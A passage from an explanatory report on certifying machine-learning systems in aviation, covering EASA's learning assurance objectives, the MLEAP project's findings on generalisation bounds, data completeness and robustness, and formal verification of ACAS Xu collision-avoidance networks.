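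LM-03 deals with the training computer and its software. The applicant states how much its case relies on them and qualifies them accordingly. In EASA's example, the credit claimed for Daedalean's TensorFlow set-up is minimal, because most of the verification is done later, on the converted model. If a fault in TensorFlow produced bad weights, the later tests would have to reveal it. The applicant therefore avoids qualifying a large general-purpose tool, but relies more on the test data.

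Under LM-04, the applicant provides a generalisation bound. If E_in is the error measured in development and E_out is the expected error in operation, the bound takes this form:

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

The applicant supplies the permitted gap ε and the probability δ that the bound does not hold. The landing system example combines error measurements with mathematical bounds based on the network's complexity. EASA concedes that complexity-based bounds are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data. It looked to the MLEAP research project for better methods.

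After training, the applicant submits curves showing how the loss and error changed during training, together with the results on the validation set (LM-05). For the landing system, these go into the learning accomplishment summary. LM-06 requires a record of any later change to the model that could affect its behaviour, such as removing weights to make it smaller. The landing system has no such changes at this stage.

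LM-07-SL requires the applicant to show that it has balanced the model's bias and variance and that it can reproduce the model's training. Here, a model has high bias if it is too simple and misses real patterns in the data, and high variance if it depends so much on its particular training examples that a slightly different set would produce a noticeably different model. Neural networks tend to have low bias and high variance.

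The record for the landing system comes from training the network repeatedly. The example varies the data in two standard ways: the bootstrap draws random samples with repetition, and the jackknife leaves out a different part each time. If the resulting networks perform about equally well, no small group of images has determined the outcome. LM-08 then requires the applicant to confirm that bias and variance meet the limits set under LM-02.

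Repeated training gives strong evidence against one kind of chance result, but all the networks learn from the same images. If most of the runways in those images have parked aircraft beside them, every network may learn to rely on the aircraft, and the networks will still agree closely with one another.

### Verifying the trained model

The applicant now measures the model on the test set and passes the results to the safety assessment (LM-09). EASA suggests different measures for different parts of the landing system's task. Precision is the share of detected runways that are real, and recall is the share of real runways that the system detects. For the position of the box around a runway, the suggested measure is the Jaccard distance:

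1 − (area shared by both boxes) / (total area covered by either box)

If the predicted and correct boxes together cover 1,000 pixels and share 800 of them, the distance is 0.2. EASA recommends this measure for choosing between models. By itself, it is weak evidence of safety, because the same overlap can produce a small or a large error in the aircraft's calculated position.

Under LM-10, the team therefore tests the model against its requirements. For the landing system, these requirements are conditions on the distribution of errors over sequences of images.

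Objective LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning that small changes to the training data or starting weights do not greatly alter the result. LM-12 covers the stability of the trained model, meaning that small fluctuations in its input, such as camera noise, do not greatly alter its output anywhere in the ODD. LM-13 covers the model's robustness in adverse conditions. The tests should include rare cases inside the ODD, such as fog if the ODD permits it, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs designed to mislead the model.

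The landing records cover these objectives unevenly. For LM-11, the team examined how performance changed during training and looked for large swings or signs that the network was memorising its data. For LM-12 and LM-13, EASA cites maps of the image areas that influence the network and an analysis of how its errors affect the calculated position. Both are useful, but neither systematically tests the network with noise, rain or misleading images across the whole ODD.

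Under LM-14, the applicant checks the generalisation bound against the test set. For the landing system, EASA cites the comparison of errors on familiar and unfamiliar runways. The applicant then writes a final description of the model (LM-15) and confirms that the verification is complete (LM-16).

Completeness under LM-16 includes evaluating performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. Eight parameters make 28 pairs, and if each parameter has five intervals, each pair has 25 combinations. The team would then need to cover 700 combinations, compared with 390,625 cells for all eight parameters together. Testing pairs can miss problems that occur only when three conditions are combined. For example, a test set could include low sun with haze, haze at long distance, and low sun at long distance, but no image with all three.

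### Moving the model onto the aircraft

The implementation objectives cover the second V of the process. The applicant first sets requirements for the conversion (IMP-01), including memory, the longest permitted running time and how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the original's. It then checks these requirements and the model description (IMP-02) and sends any new requirements to the safety assessors (IMP-03).

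Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every change to the model and assesses its effect. Some changes only remove parts needed for training but not for operation. Others alter the arithmetic, for example by storing numbers in a simpler format. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour or performance, EASA requires the applicant to return to the learning stage and verify it there.

The team then writes the inference software under the existing rules (IMP-05), including the document through which EASA accepts DO-178C. Conventional assurance still covers the code that does the model's arithmetic. EASA notes that graphics processors will need new guidance because their parallel operations can interfere with each other in complex ways.

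Most of the remaining objectives require the applicant to repeat earlier tests on the converted model. The applicant shows that the conversion has preserved the model's properties (IMP-06) and assesses differences between the training and verification computers (IMP-07). It reruns the test set (IMP-08), repeats the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09 and IMP-10), and tests the constituent against its requirements on the target hardware and with its real sensors (IMP-11). It then confirms that this work is complete (IMP-12).

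For the landing system, EASA can offer only a strategy, which is to do most of the verification directly on the converted model. The flight tests used uncertified hardware because of time constraints, so the studies contain no measurements from a production version.

Two further objectives apply throughout the process. Under CM-01, the applicant keeps every version of the data, the model and the tools under control, so that it can reproduce the approved model and investigate problems years later. The landing system's digital fingerprints serve this purpose. Under QA-01, the applicant ensures that the team has followed its plans and dealt with any departures, with as much independence as the assurance level requires. EASA's record for the landing system consists of the batch inspection of labels and a statement that the other processes are automated with qualified tools. The inspections are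 evidence that someone checked the labels, but not that an independent person checked whether the team had followed its plan.

### How the ODD replaces links to code

In the conventional autopilot, a reviewer could trace the flare requirement to a few lines of code and then to the tests. Suppose the landing system must work in light haze at three kilometres. The reviewer can trace this condition from the operational domain to the ODD, then to a data quality requirement, and then to the training images that satisfy it. Version records connect those images to a particular set of weights, and test results show how well that set performs in haze, but the reviewer can't trace the condition to the individual weights responsible for handling it.

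These links can reveal missing data much as conventional ones reveal missing code. They are worse at exposing behaviour that nobody specified, because the ODD contains only conditions that someone thought to list. If parked aircraft are not among them, the network could learn to look for them even when the data satisfies every requirement.

EASA addresses part of this weakness through development explainability, which means giving engineers, regulators and accident investigators useful information about how the model produces its results. The applicant identifies who needs explanations (EXP-01), what they need them for (EXP-02) and which methods will provide them (EXP-03). The purposes should include finding remaining bias in the model and supporting the case that it has no unintended behaviour. An explanation can cover a single output or the whole model, in the latter case for example by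 showing which patterns most strongly activate parts of it.

For the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of an image and measured how much the network's output changed. Squares that caused large changes appeared bright on a heat map. EASA notes that such maps could expose a network that relies on nearby objects or on markings peculiar to certain runways. If the parked aircraft had appeared bright, the engineers would have discovered a dependence that tracing data requirements could not show them. However, a map covers only the images that someone examines, and it shows where the network responds but not what it has learned to recognise there. EASA describes these methods as a subject of current research.

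Other objectives require checks while the system is in service. The system must estimate confidence in its outputs (EXP-04), monitor whether its inputs remain within the ODD (EXP-05), and monitor its outputs and the confidence estimates for them (EXP-06 and EXP-07). It must record the results of this monitoring (EXP-08) and enough other data to explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). The landing system records its inputs and outputs alongside readings from other sensors, so investigators could compare its guidance with the GPS position.

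### How far EASA wants the black box opened

EASA states that learning assurance should open the black box "as much as practicable". This rules out black-box acceptance as a general approach, because good test results would satisfy only a few of the 48 objectives. But it does not require anyone to explain each weight. EASA acknowledges that even the full W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

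An applicant that cannot fully cover the learning assurance and explainability objectives must decide whether the remaining risk needs an additional layer of protection (SRM-01) and, if so, provide one (SRM-02). A monitor might check the network's output and switch to a conventional backup when the output looks wrong. The pilot might also have a switch to turn the function off. EASA also mentions licensing an AI system, somewhat as authorities license people. These measures cannot make up for an inadequate safety or security assessment.

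EASA does not define how much coverage is enough. It expects mitigation to be more likely for critical functions and for systems with more authority, and it lets the applicant consider service experience. Two applicants with similar gaps could therefore reach different conclusions, and EASA would have to decide project by project.

In the landing example, EASA considers that the system can fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, and therefore lists no additional mitigation. That may be true of a future product, but an applicant whose records had the same gaps as the studies, including the missing test set, would struggle to argue that its system needed no additional mitigation.

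EASA still requires evidence about the training process when a model is bought ready-made, even though the buyer may know little about how the supplier trained it. The buyer first assesses whether the model suits its new purpose and has adequate documentation (RU-01). It does not have to write training requirements under LM-02, and it prepares only a test set. For the other training objectives, including the generalisation bound and the stability of the learning algorithm, it relies on the supplier's documents. If those are insufficient, the buyer must meet the objectives itself.

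Applicants can sometimes produce evidence after the original development. If an applicant wants to use a Level D model at Level C, EASA allows reverse engineering to produce records that are missing or inadequate. A team can describe an existing model this way, but it cannot show later that developers never looked at the test set unless someone controlled access during development.

### The limits on critical uses

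EASA will initially accept supervised-learning applications only if their AI/ML constituents contain no items at airborne assurance levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only Level D. EASA says it set the first limit because there is still little experience with the guidance and some of the most demanding objectives lack an accepted method at the highest levels. The limit for unsupervised learning is tighter partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to establish without labels.

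In conventional systems, designers can sometimes lower the level of an item by adding an independent item that protects against its errors. Until EASA has more experience with machine learning, it does not allow this inside a machine-learning constituent, so designers cannot use it to avoid the limits.

EASA's own example, the landing system, may exceed these limits. EASA says the system can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, which corresponds to Level B for large aeroplanes. On that scale, it would be too critical for EASA to accept at first, even though it only displays information. But EASA does not assign the example an assurance level, and authorities often accept lower levels for the same severity in light aircraft, so a light-aircraft version might still qualify.

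### What to show, but not how to show it

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. They tried to supply some of what was missing, concentrating on the early steps because later work on data and testing depends on an adequate ODD.

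Werner and colleagues' method begins with a description of the current system, the reasons for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks and the situations in which people will use it. The developers then define the operational domain, break the system into functions and derive the ODD, recording both domains in fixed-format tables. Finally, they use the ODD to help choose the network's inputs. The researchers applied the method to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice for pilots. They report that it produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts had for the same use.

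A more detailed ODD is easier to check, but the detail does not prove that the developers have included every condition that matters. The method also addresses only seven objectives, three of which (DA-03, DA-06 and LM-01) belong to learning assurance. The researchers say this is not enough for a complete assurance case. The method omits the objectives on data completeness, generalisation and robustness, where an applicant most needs to know what EASA would accept.

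EASA has a reasonable defence, since aviation regulators normally state a result and leave the method open, and DO-178C also gives developers considerable freedom. But companies using DO-178C can look at decades of approved projects to judge how much evidence is enough. A company applying LM-04 or DM-07 has no such history, so it could follow every step and hand over every record without knowing whether EASA would consider its data complete or its generalisation bound tight enough.

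## The MLEAP project: testing whether generalisation can be shown

A research project called Machine Learning Application Approval, or MLEAP, looked for methods that applicants could use to meet the more difficult of EASA's learning assurance objectives. The project ran from May 3, 2022 to May 2, 2024 and had a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA's leaflet, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded the project, and the European Commission delegated management of the contract to EASA.

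Three organisations carried out the MLEAP project. Airbus Protect is a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus, LNE is France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and Numalis sells software for checking neural networks. They studied how to tell whether a data set is complete and representative, how to show that a model generalises, and how to check that it stays stable and robust when its inputs change.

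The consortium tested methods on small practice problems, then on three aviation applications: transcribing air traffic control radio, finding damage on aircraft fuselages, and advising drones how to avoid collisions. The third is unusual because the correct answer for every input is known. EASA published the results in May 2024 in *Machine Learning Application Approval*, with a notice that the opinions are the contractors' and not EASA's.

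### What a separate test set can show

Suppose a model is finished, and its developers try it on n examples that played no part in its development. It gets 3% of them wrong. Another n examples would give a slightly different figure, purely by chance. A standard result in probability, which the consortium cites as the Chernoff bound, limits how far the measured error is likely to be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ:

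gap ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 examples and a 1% chance of being wrong (δ = 0.01), ln(2/δ) is about 5.3. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The true error is therefore very probably between 1.4% and 4.6%.

The formula holds for any model, whatever its size and however the developers trained it, as long as they did not use the test set to choose it. It also requires the examples to be independent draws from the conditions in which the model will operate.

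In its report to EASA, the consortium calculates that a gap of 0.0001 at 99% confidence would take 265 million test examples. The number of examples needed grows quadratically as the gap shrinks, not exponentially as the consortium describes it, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per input, the formula would require about 26 billion examples to reduce the gap to the size of that rate. This is more than necessary, because the formula allows for error rates near 50%, where chance affects test results most. If the model makes no errors in testing, the calculation that Butler and Finelli used for conventional software requires about 460,000 examples at 99% confidence. A single failure would raise that to about 664,000. Either total might be feasible for short recordings or photographs, but the examples must all be independent, and consecutive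 images from one approach are not.

### Why complexity bounds fail for large networks

Developers usually have far more training data than test data, so a guarantee based on the training data would be attractive. The formula above can't provide one, because training selects the weights that suit those particular examples. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. Citing that person's ten heads as evidence of skill would be the same mistake as applying the formula to the training data.

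The remedy is to allow for every model that training could have selected. If there are M possible models, the bound becomes:

gap ≤ √( (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of training examples, and ln M is a simple measure of the model's complexity. A network with W weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2³²ᵂ forms, so ln M is about 22.2W. If the network has as many weights as there are training examples, the permitted gap is about 3.3, or 330 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is what mathematicians call vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

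The limit falls to 100 percentage points at about 11 examples per weight, and to 5 points at about 4,400 examples per weight. The consortium's dent detector had about 7 million weights and 3,659 training images, which gives a limit of about 14,600 percentage points.

Researchers have devised subtler bounds that replace ln M with other measures. Some depend on how far training moves the model from an initial guess about its weights, and others on how much the model changes when one training example changes. The consortium selected 13 bounds from the literature and computed most of them for Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes. The collection has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

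The consortium built six networks, with between about 570,000 and 22 million weights, and measured their cross-entropy loss. This is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. In properly trained networks, the loss on new images exceeded the training loss by 0.4 at most. Even when computed after training, the bounds on this gap ranged from 1.2 to 147.

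The bounds were also an unreliable guide to design. Among the networks without convolutional layers, the smallest had the best bounds, but one with eleven layers had the best validation results.

The consortium then redesigned a network to suit the bounds, cutting it from 8.3 million weights to about 425,000. One limit on the gap between training loss and true loss fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Added to a training loss of about 0.2, this guaranteed with 95% confidence that the true loss was below 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 37%. The redesign also lowered accuracy on the test set from 91% to 89%.

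After training, four bounds gave limits between 15 and 4,642 for the dent detector and between 7 and 16,425 for the speech recogniser, which had about 310 million weights. These limits were far too high to be useful, and the consortium estimated that useful ones would take more than a billion training examples. The limits were small only for the collision-avoidance networks, which had about 13,000 weights each and millions of examples.

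This exposes a weakness in EASA's objectives. An applicant supplies a generalisation bound under LM-04, then checks it against the test set under LM-14. The check is easiest to pass when the bound is too loose to be useful, since almost any test result falls within a limit of 4,642. The consortium acknowledged in its report to EASA that its vacuous bounds passed the LM-14 check but gave no acceptable assurance about new data.

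### Speech recognition at familiar and unfamiliar airports

The speech experiment shows how much can go wrong even when the test set is properly separate. The task was to transcribe radio exchanges between controllers and pilots with a word error rate of 10% or less. This rate is the number of words the system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in the sentence. If a controller says "turn left heading two one zero" and the system writes "two five zero" for the heading, one word in six is wrong and the error rate is 17%. A misheard word in a greeting would count the same, so the rate does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

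Airbus supplied 6,826 recordings from French airports, about five hours of audio, and a model built with Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit. The model combined a neural network with older statistical methods and was fast enough for live use. The consortium compared it with two versions of Wav2Vec2, a much larger neural network that other researchers had already trained on public air traffic recordings. It tested all three models on Airbus recordings and on ATCO2, a public collection of 560 recordings with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents. It then fine-tuned the Wav2Vec2 models by continuing their training on Airbus data.

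| Model | Word error rate, Airbus | Word error rate, ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus's Kaldi model | 11.4% | 91.1% |
| Wav2Vec2, version 1 | 43.7% | 45.5% |
| Version 1 after fine-tuning | 15.1% | 28.8% |
| Wav2Vec2, version 2 | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| Version 2 after fine-tuning | 14.8% | 29.9% |

No model met the 10% target. Airbus's model came closest on its own recordings and failed almost completely on the others. The consortium attributed the failure to accents and place names that were new to the model, different recording equipment, and the model's design. The fine-tuned models were better at handling both collections, but nobody had tested whether they could run in real time. The consortium had already ruled out a model based on OpenAI's Whisper, partly because it was too slow.

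The held-out formula would not have predicted the collapse on ATCO2, where the model got nine words in ten wrong. Airbus's test set was a tenth of its recordings, or about 683. If each recording's error rate is taken to lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives a maximum gap of 6.2 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate should be below about 17.7%. That bound is reasonable for more recordings from the same source, but it does not apply to ATCO2.

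### Why evidence about data collection cannot be dropped

The mathematics can be extended to allow for a difference between testing and operation. Let τ be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of inputs. For an error measured between 0 and 1:

error in operation ≤ error under test conditions + τ

If nine in ten transmissions resembled the Airbus recordings and one in ten resembled ATCO2, the overall word error rate would be 0.9 × 11.4% + 0.1 × 91.1%, or about 19.4%, which is above the 17.7% limit. Collecting more French recordings would tighten the statistical part of the calculation but would not change τ.

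This condition is strict for rare failures, because supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per input this way would also require τ to be below 10⁻⁵. A single situation that arises once in 100,000 inputs and is missing from the test data could use up the whole allowance. Developers can't work out τ from the test set alone, because τ depends on what the test set is missing. They also need to know how they obtained the examples and what the system will encounter in service.

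One of the consortium's experiments shows that adding training data can make a model worse when the extra data do not resemble those found in operation. The consortium enlarged the Fashion-MNIST training set with slightly rotated and shifted copies of the pictures, up to a total of a million. The error on the unaltered test images fell until there were about 100,000 training images, then rose again. Beyond that point, a formula based only on the number of examples would still have given steadily better guarantees, although the model was getting worse.

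Conformal prediction, which the consortium suggested as a supplement to bounds, also relies on the assumption. The method gives a range of answers instead of a single one. Developers use held-out examples to find how wide the range must be to include the right answer in, say, 99% of cases, then apply the same width to new inputs. Statisticians call the method distribution-free because it works whatever the distribution of the data, but the new inputs must come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. A range calibrated at French airports is therefore not guaranteed to include the right answer as often in Prague.

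Mathematical proof is an exception. If someone proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region, it no longer matters how often each input occurs. The applicant must then show that real inputs stay inside the region, which is difficult for sounds or photographs.

The held-out calculation is therefore worthless without evidence about where the test data came from, but it needs no information about how the developers trained the model. Training records may still be useful. The consortium points out that a good average can hide poor performance in part of the ODD, and knowing how a model learned may help engineers work out where to look for it.

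### Finding dents and lightning strikes

Airbus supplied photographs of fuselages for the inspection experiment, which had a target of 95% accuracy in detecting damage. The consortium fine-tuned YOLOv5, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects, once for dents and once for lightning strikes.

The detector's average precision for dents, a score that combines precision and recall, was 62% on 522 test images containing 193 dents. It was 69% for dents lit by a lamp, whose beam changes shape on a dented surface, and 55% for dents in ambient light. The training set had only 28 images of lightning strikes, which did not cover every lighting condition, paint colour or camera angle. The detector found 7 of the 11 strikes in the test images. Even if those 11 were independent examples, the held-out formula would give a possible gap of 49 percentage points, so the true detection rate could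 be anywhere from about 15% to 100%.

A newer network, YOLOv8, did better on dents. Its small version found 85% of them, and 86% of its detections were correct. On lightning strikes, precision was 99% but recall was only 38%, or 5 strikes out of 13. The consortium counted this as reaching the accuracy target, while noting that the network missed many strikes. A detector that misses most of the damage does not meet an inspector's needs, even if the damage it reports is almost always real. The image counts for these comparisons match the validation sets, not the test sets, so the results are weaker evidence of how the network would perform on new photographs.

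### Measuring completeness and representativeness

The consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging data sets. Hardly any measured completeness or representativeness directly, so the consortium tried methods designed for related purposes.

| Method | What it examines | The consortium's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum uncovered patterns | Combinations of recorded attributes with too few examples | Useful if the attributes are on record |
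| Principal component analysis | Clusters and gaps in a simplified map of the data | Useful, but needs interpretation |
| Entropy | How varied the images and their labels are | A coarse check |
| Neuron coverage | Which parts of a trained network the data activate | Usable after training, at several thresholds |
| Cleanlab, a data-checking tool | Suspect labels, duplicates and blurred images | No useful result on completeness here |
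| Feature space characterisation | How examples spread within and between classes | Inconclusive |

In the first method, the consortium counted the air traffic recordings for each combination of the speaker's sex, accent and role, using notes that came with the recordings, and looked for the broadest combinations with too few examples. Women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents were among the rarest pairs of attributes. The method identifies specific gaps that a developer can fill or test separately, but only among attributes that someone noted, and many of the speakers' roles were unknown.

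Tabular data suit this approach because every column has a meaning. An engineer can compare the range and distribution of aircraft speeds in a table with the speeds expected in service. In a photograph, the columns are pixels, and an engineer who knows that pixel 40,000 takes every shade of grey still cannot tell whether the data include dents on white paint at dusk. There are also too many possible images to check individually. Even a 28 × 28 picture in pure black and white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible forms, about 10²³⁶. Developers must first reduce images to a few meaningful quantities, and their choice of quantities determines which gaps in the data they can find.

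Principal component analysis makes the reduction automatically. It finds the directions in which the images differ most, then maps each image by its position along the first two. To use it on the fuselage photographs, the consortium cropped each image to the damaged area, converted it to grey and padded the crops to a common size. Padding made up about three-quarters of a typical crop. The dents formed a fairly even cloud on the map, while the lightning strikes formed one tight cluster and a few widely scattered points. This could mean either that strikes look much alike and the data set contained some untypical ones, or that strikes vary enormously and the data set covered them poorly, but the map was not enough to tell which.

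The consortium then added 20 altered copies of each lightning image. The gaps on the map filled in, which the consortium took as a sign of better completeness. But when it trained YOLOv5 on the enlarged set, precision fell from 70% to 54% and recall from 50% to 46%. The size of the drop is uncertain because it was measured against only 13 strikes. Still, an applicant could have submitted the fuller map as evidence of better data even though the detector had not improved.

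The consortium told EASA that the field was at "a low degree of maturity" and that developers should never rely on a single method. It advised them to assess the data against the ODD before training and then use the trained model's behaviour to look for further gaps in the data. Both steps need experts who know what the system will encounter.

### Checking robustness

EASA's *MLEAP* executive summary compares three ways of checking whether a model withstands disturbances, including statistical and empirical methods. Statistical methods apply chosen disturbances to many test inputs and measure the results. The consortium judged them suitable for most properties, including the stability of the training algorithm, but they can only sample the possible inputs. Empirical methods, such as field trials and expert review of outputs, are practical but give only a black-box view of the system. The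 consortium would consider them for low-criticality applications.

Formal methods use proof. One of them, abstract interpretation, passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating the calculation through every layer gives limits on the final output. If the network's answer is the same throughout those limits, no disturbance within the input range can change it. But the limits widen as the calculation proceeds, so the method may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

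Most such proofs are local. A proof might cover every small change in brightness to one photograph of a dent, but not to the next photograph. It also does not show that the answer for the original photograph was right. The consortium found that formal methods gave stronger results than sampling but worked less well on large networks, and it recommended combining methods. Numalis, one of the partners, sells a tool based on abstract interpretation, so it had a commercial interest in this part of the work.

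### What the consortium recommended

The consortium proposed a six-step version of the W-shaped process. In it, developers estimate how much data they need before choosing a model, go back to the data if the trained model misses its targets, and repeat the checks whenever the wider system's requirements change.

The consortium recommended generalisation assurance, its term for a collection of evidence, instead of a single bound. This evidence includes statistical comparisons between models, simulations of different conditions, conformal prediction, and analysis of the data and the remaining errors. For data, it suggested that EASA start by requiring developers to document how they ensured completeness and representativeness and why they chose those methods. Experts would judge whether the work is sufficient.

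These recommendations are sensible but leave much to judgement. Several weak indications do not establish a known probability of failure, especially if they all rest on the same unrepresentative data. The consortium said that existing data methods cover classification reasonably well but transcription much less well, and that it could not draw firm conclusions from the bounds for deep networks. It also left the acceptance criteria to each project, so an applicant with a large network still has to persuade EASA that its evidence is enough.

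## A collision-avoidance network whose correct answers are known

Most of the difficulties described so far arise because nobody can write down the right output for every input. ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that the MLEAP consortium used as its third application, is an exception. Its developers computed its advice in advance and stored it in very large tables. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the tables while using far less memory. Engineers can compare such a network with the tables across its whole range of inputs, and can sometimes prove how it behaves on every input in a region.

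### From tables to networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain how the tables were made in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). The developers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each manoeuvre has a stated probability of leading to each possible next situation. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes, to score every manoeuvre in every situation. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

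Each situation has seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the seventh is the system's previous advisory. The output is a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

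The results of the original calculation filled hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still took more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 MB that could run on existing avionics. Their first network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five inputs.

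The table is small enough that testing can cover every entry. Julian and colleagues report that one calculation takes 0.6 milliseconds, so a computer could run the first network on all 120 million situations in 20 hours. They compared the network's advisories with the table's and found that they differed in 2.02% of situations, or about 2.4 million.

Whether such disagreements matter depends on where they occur. In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions with the tables was about 1.47 per 10,000 encounters. With the first set of 45 networks, it was 1.85. After two changes to the training, the networks' rate fell to 1.45, which is too close to the tables' rate to show that the networks are safer.

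### A safety property in inequalities

The grid points are only part of the input space, and real encounters nearly always fall between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove statements about the 45 networks for every input in a continuous region. In plain words, their third property requires that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not report clear of conflict. The region consists of all inputs that satisfy these conditions:

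- Distance: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet.
- Direction of the intruder: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- Relative heading: ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, or within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.
- Speeds: at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

The lowest score is the best in these networks, so the clear-of-conflict score must not be the lowest of the five. A solver searches the region for a violation, which is an input whose clear-of-conflict score is less than or equal to each of the other four. If there is none, the property holds throughout the region.

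A network could satisfy the property and still give its first warning far too late, because aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second would cover 1,800 feet in under a second.

### How a solver finds a proof or a counterexample

Each of a network's 300 hidden units computes a weighted sum x and outputs max(0, x). The sums are linear, and the simplex method, a standard procedure, can solve a set of linear equations and inequalities or show that it has no solution. But the maximum is not linear, because each unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Checking every combination of these two cases could require solving 2³⁰⁰ linear problems, or about 10⁹⁰.

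A network with two units shows how splitting into cases works. Suppose the input v lies between −1 and 1, the output is max(0, v) + max(0, −v), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the limits shows only that the output is at most 2. Splitting on the first unit proves the limit of 1. If v is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and the output is v, which is at most 1. If v is below 0, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −v, which is also at most 1.

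Reluplex avoids most of the splits. It allows a unit's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, and once a unit's input can only be positive or only negative, that unit no longer needs splitting. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If every case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex has proved the property. If any case yields a consistent set of values, it has found a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

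### What the solvers proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on most or all of the 45. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report newer results for the same properties in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table compares results for six of these properties.

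| Property | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | Hours | Best tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 time-outs | 110 | 45 proofs |
| 2. In the same situation, clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 | 2 proofs, 34 counterexamples |
| 3. For a close, head-on intruder, clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 | 42 proofs |
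| 6. For an intruder far enough away, clear of conflict is the best advisory | 1 | Proof | 50 | Proof |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Time-out | – | Counterexample |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left, it advises weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Counterexample | 11 | Counterexample |

In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds on property 1, while Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup. The competition's totals imply that property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time, is false.

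A counterexample does not always mean that the network is wrong. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. In the counterexample to property 8, the network's output differed from the table's. This was a real error, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The tools have also improved on larger networks. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), which fed into MLEAP's work on robustness, concluded that such methods needed to scale better. In the 2026 competition, seven tools solved all 62 problems about networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from up to 800 input values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, roughly 10,000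 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. However, it solved only 63% of a set of image problems that included deliberately hard ones. The competition also grew, from the eight teams that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* to eleven in 2026.

### Falling back on the tables

Even if all ten properties hold, they cover only part of what ACAS Xu must do. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) uses the tables as the specification because they are part of the industry standard for the system. Its hybrid design uses the networks where they provably match the tables and keeps a small part of the tables for everywhere else. The tables take up 4 GB and the networks 3 MB, according to *ANITI DAYS 2023* (Pagetti, 2023).

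Neighbouring grid points mark out boxes in the input space. For each box, Damour and colleagues listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners, then tried to prove that the network gives only those advisories anywhere inside. About 87% of the boxes had only one permitted advisory, because the table gives the same one at every corner. In flight, a checking module finds the box that contains the current encounter. It uses the network if the proof succeeded for that box, and the stored part of the table if it did not.

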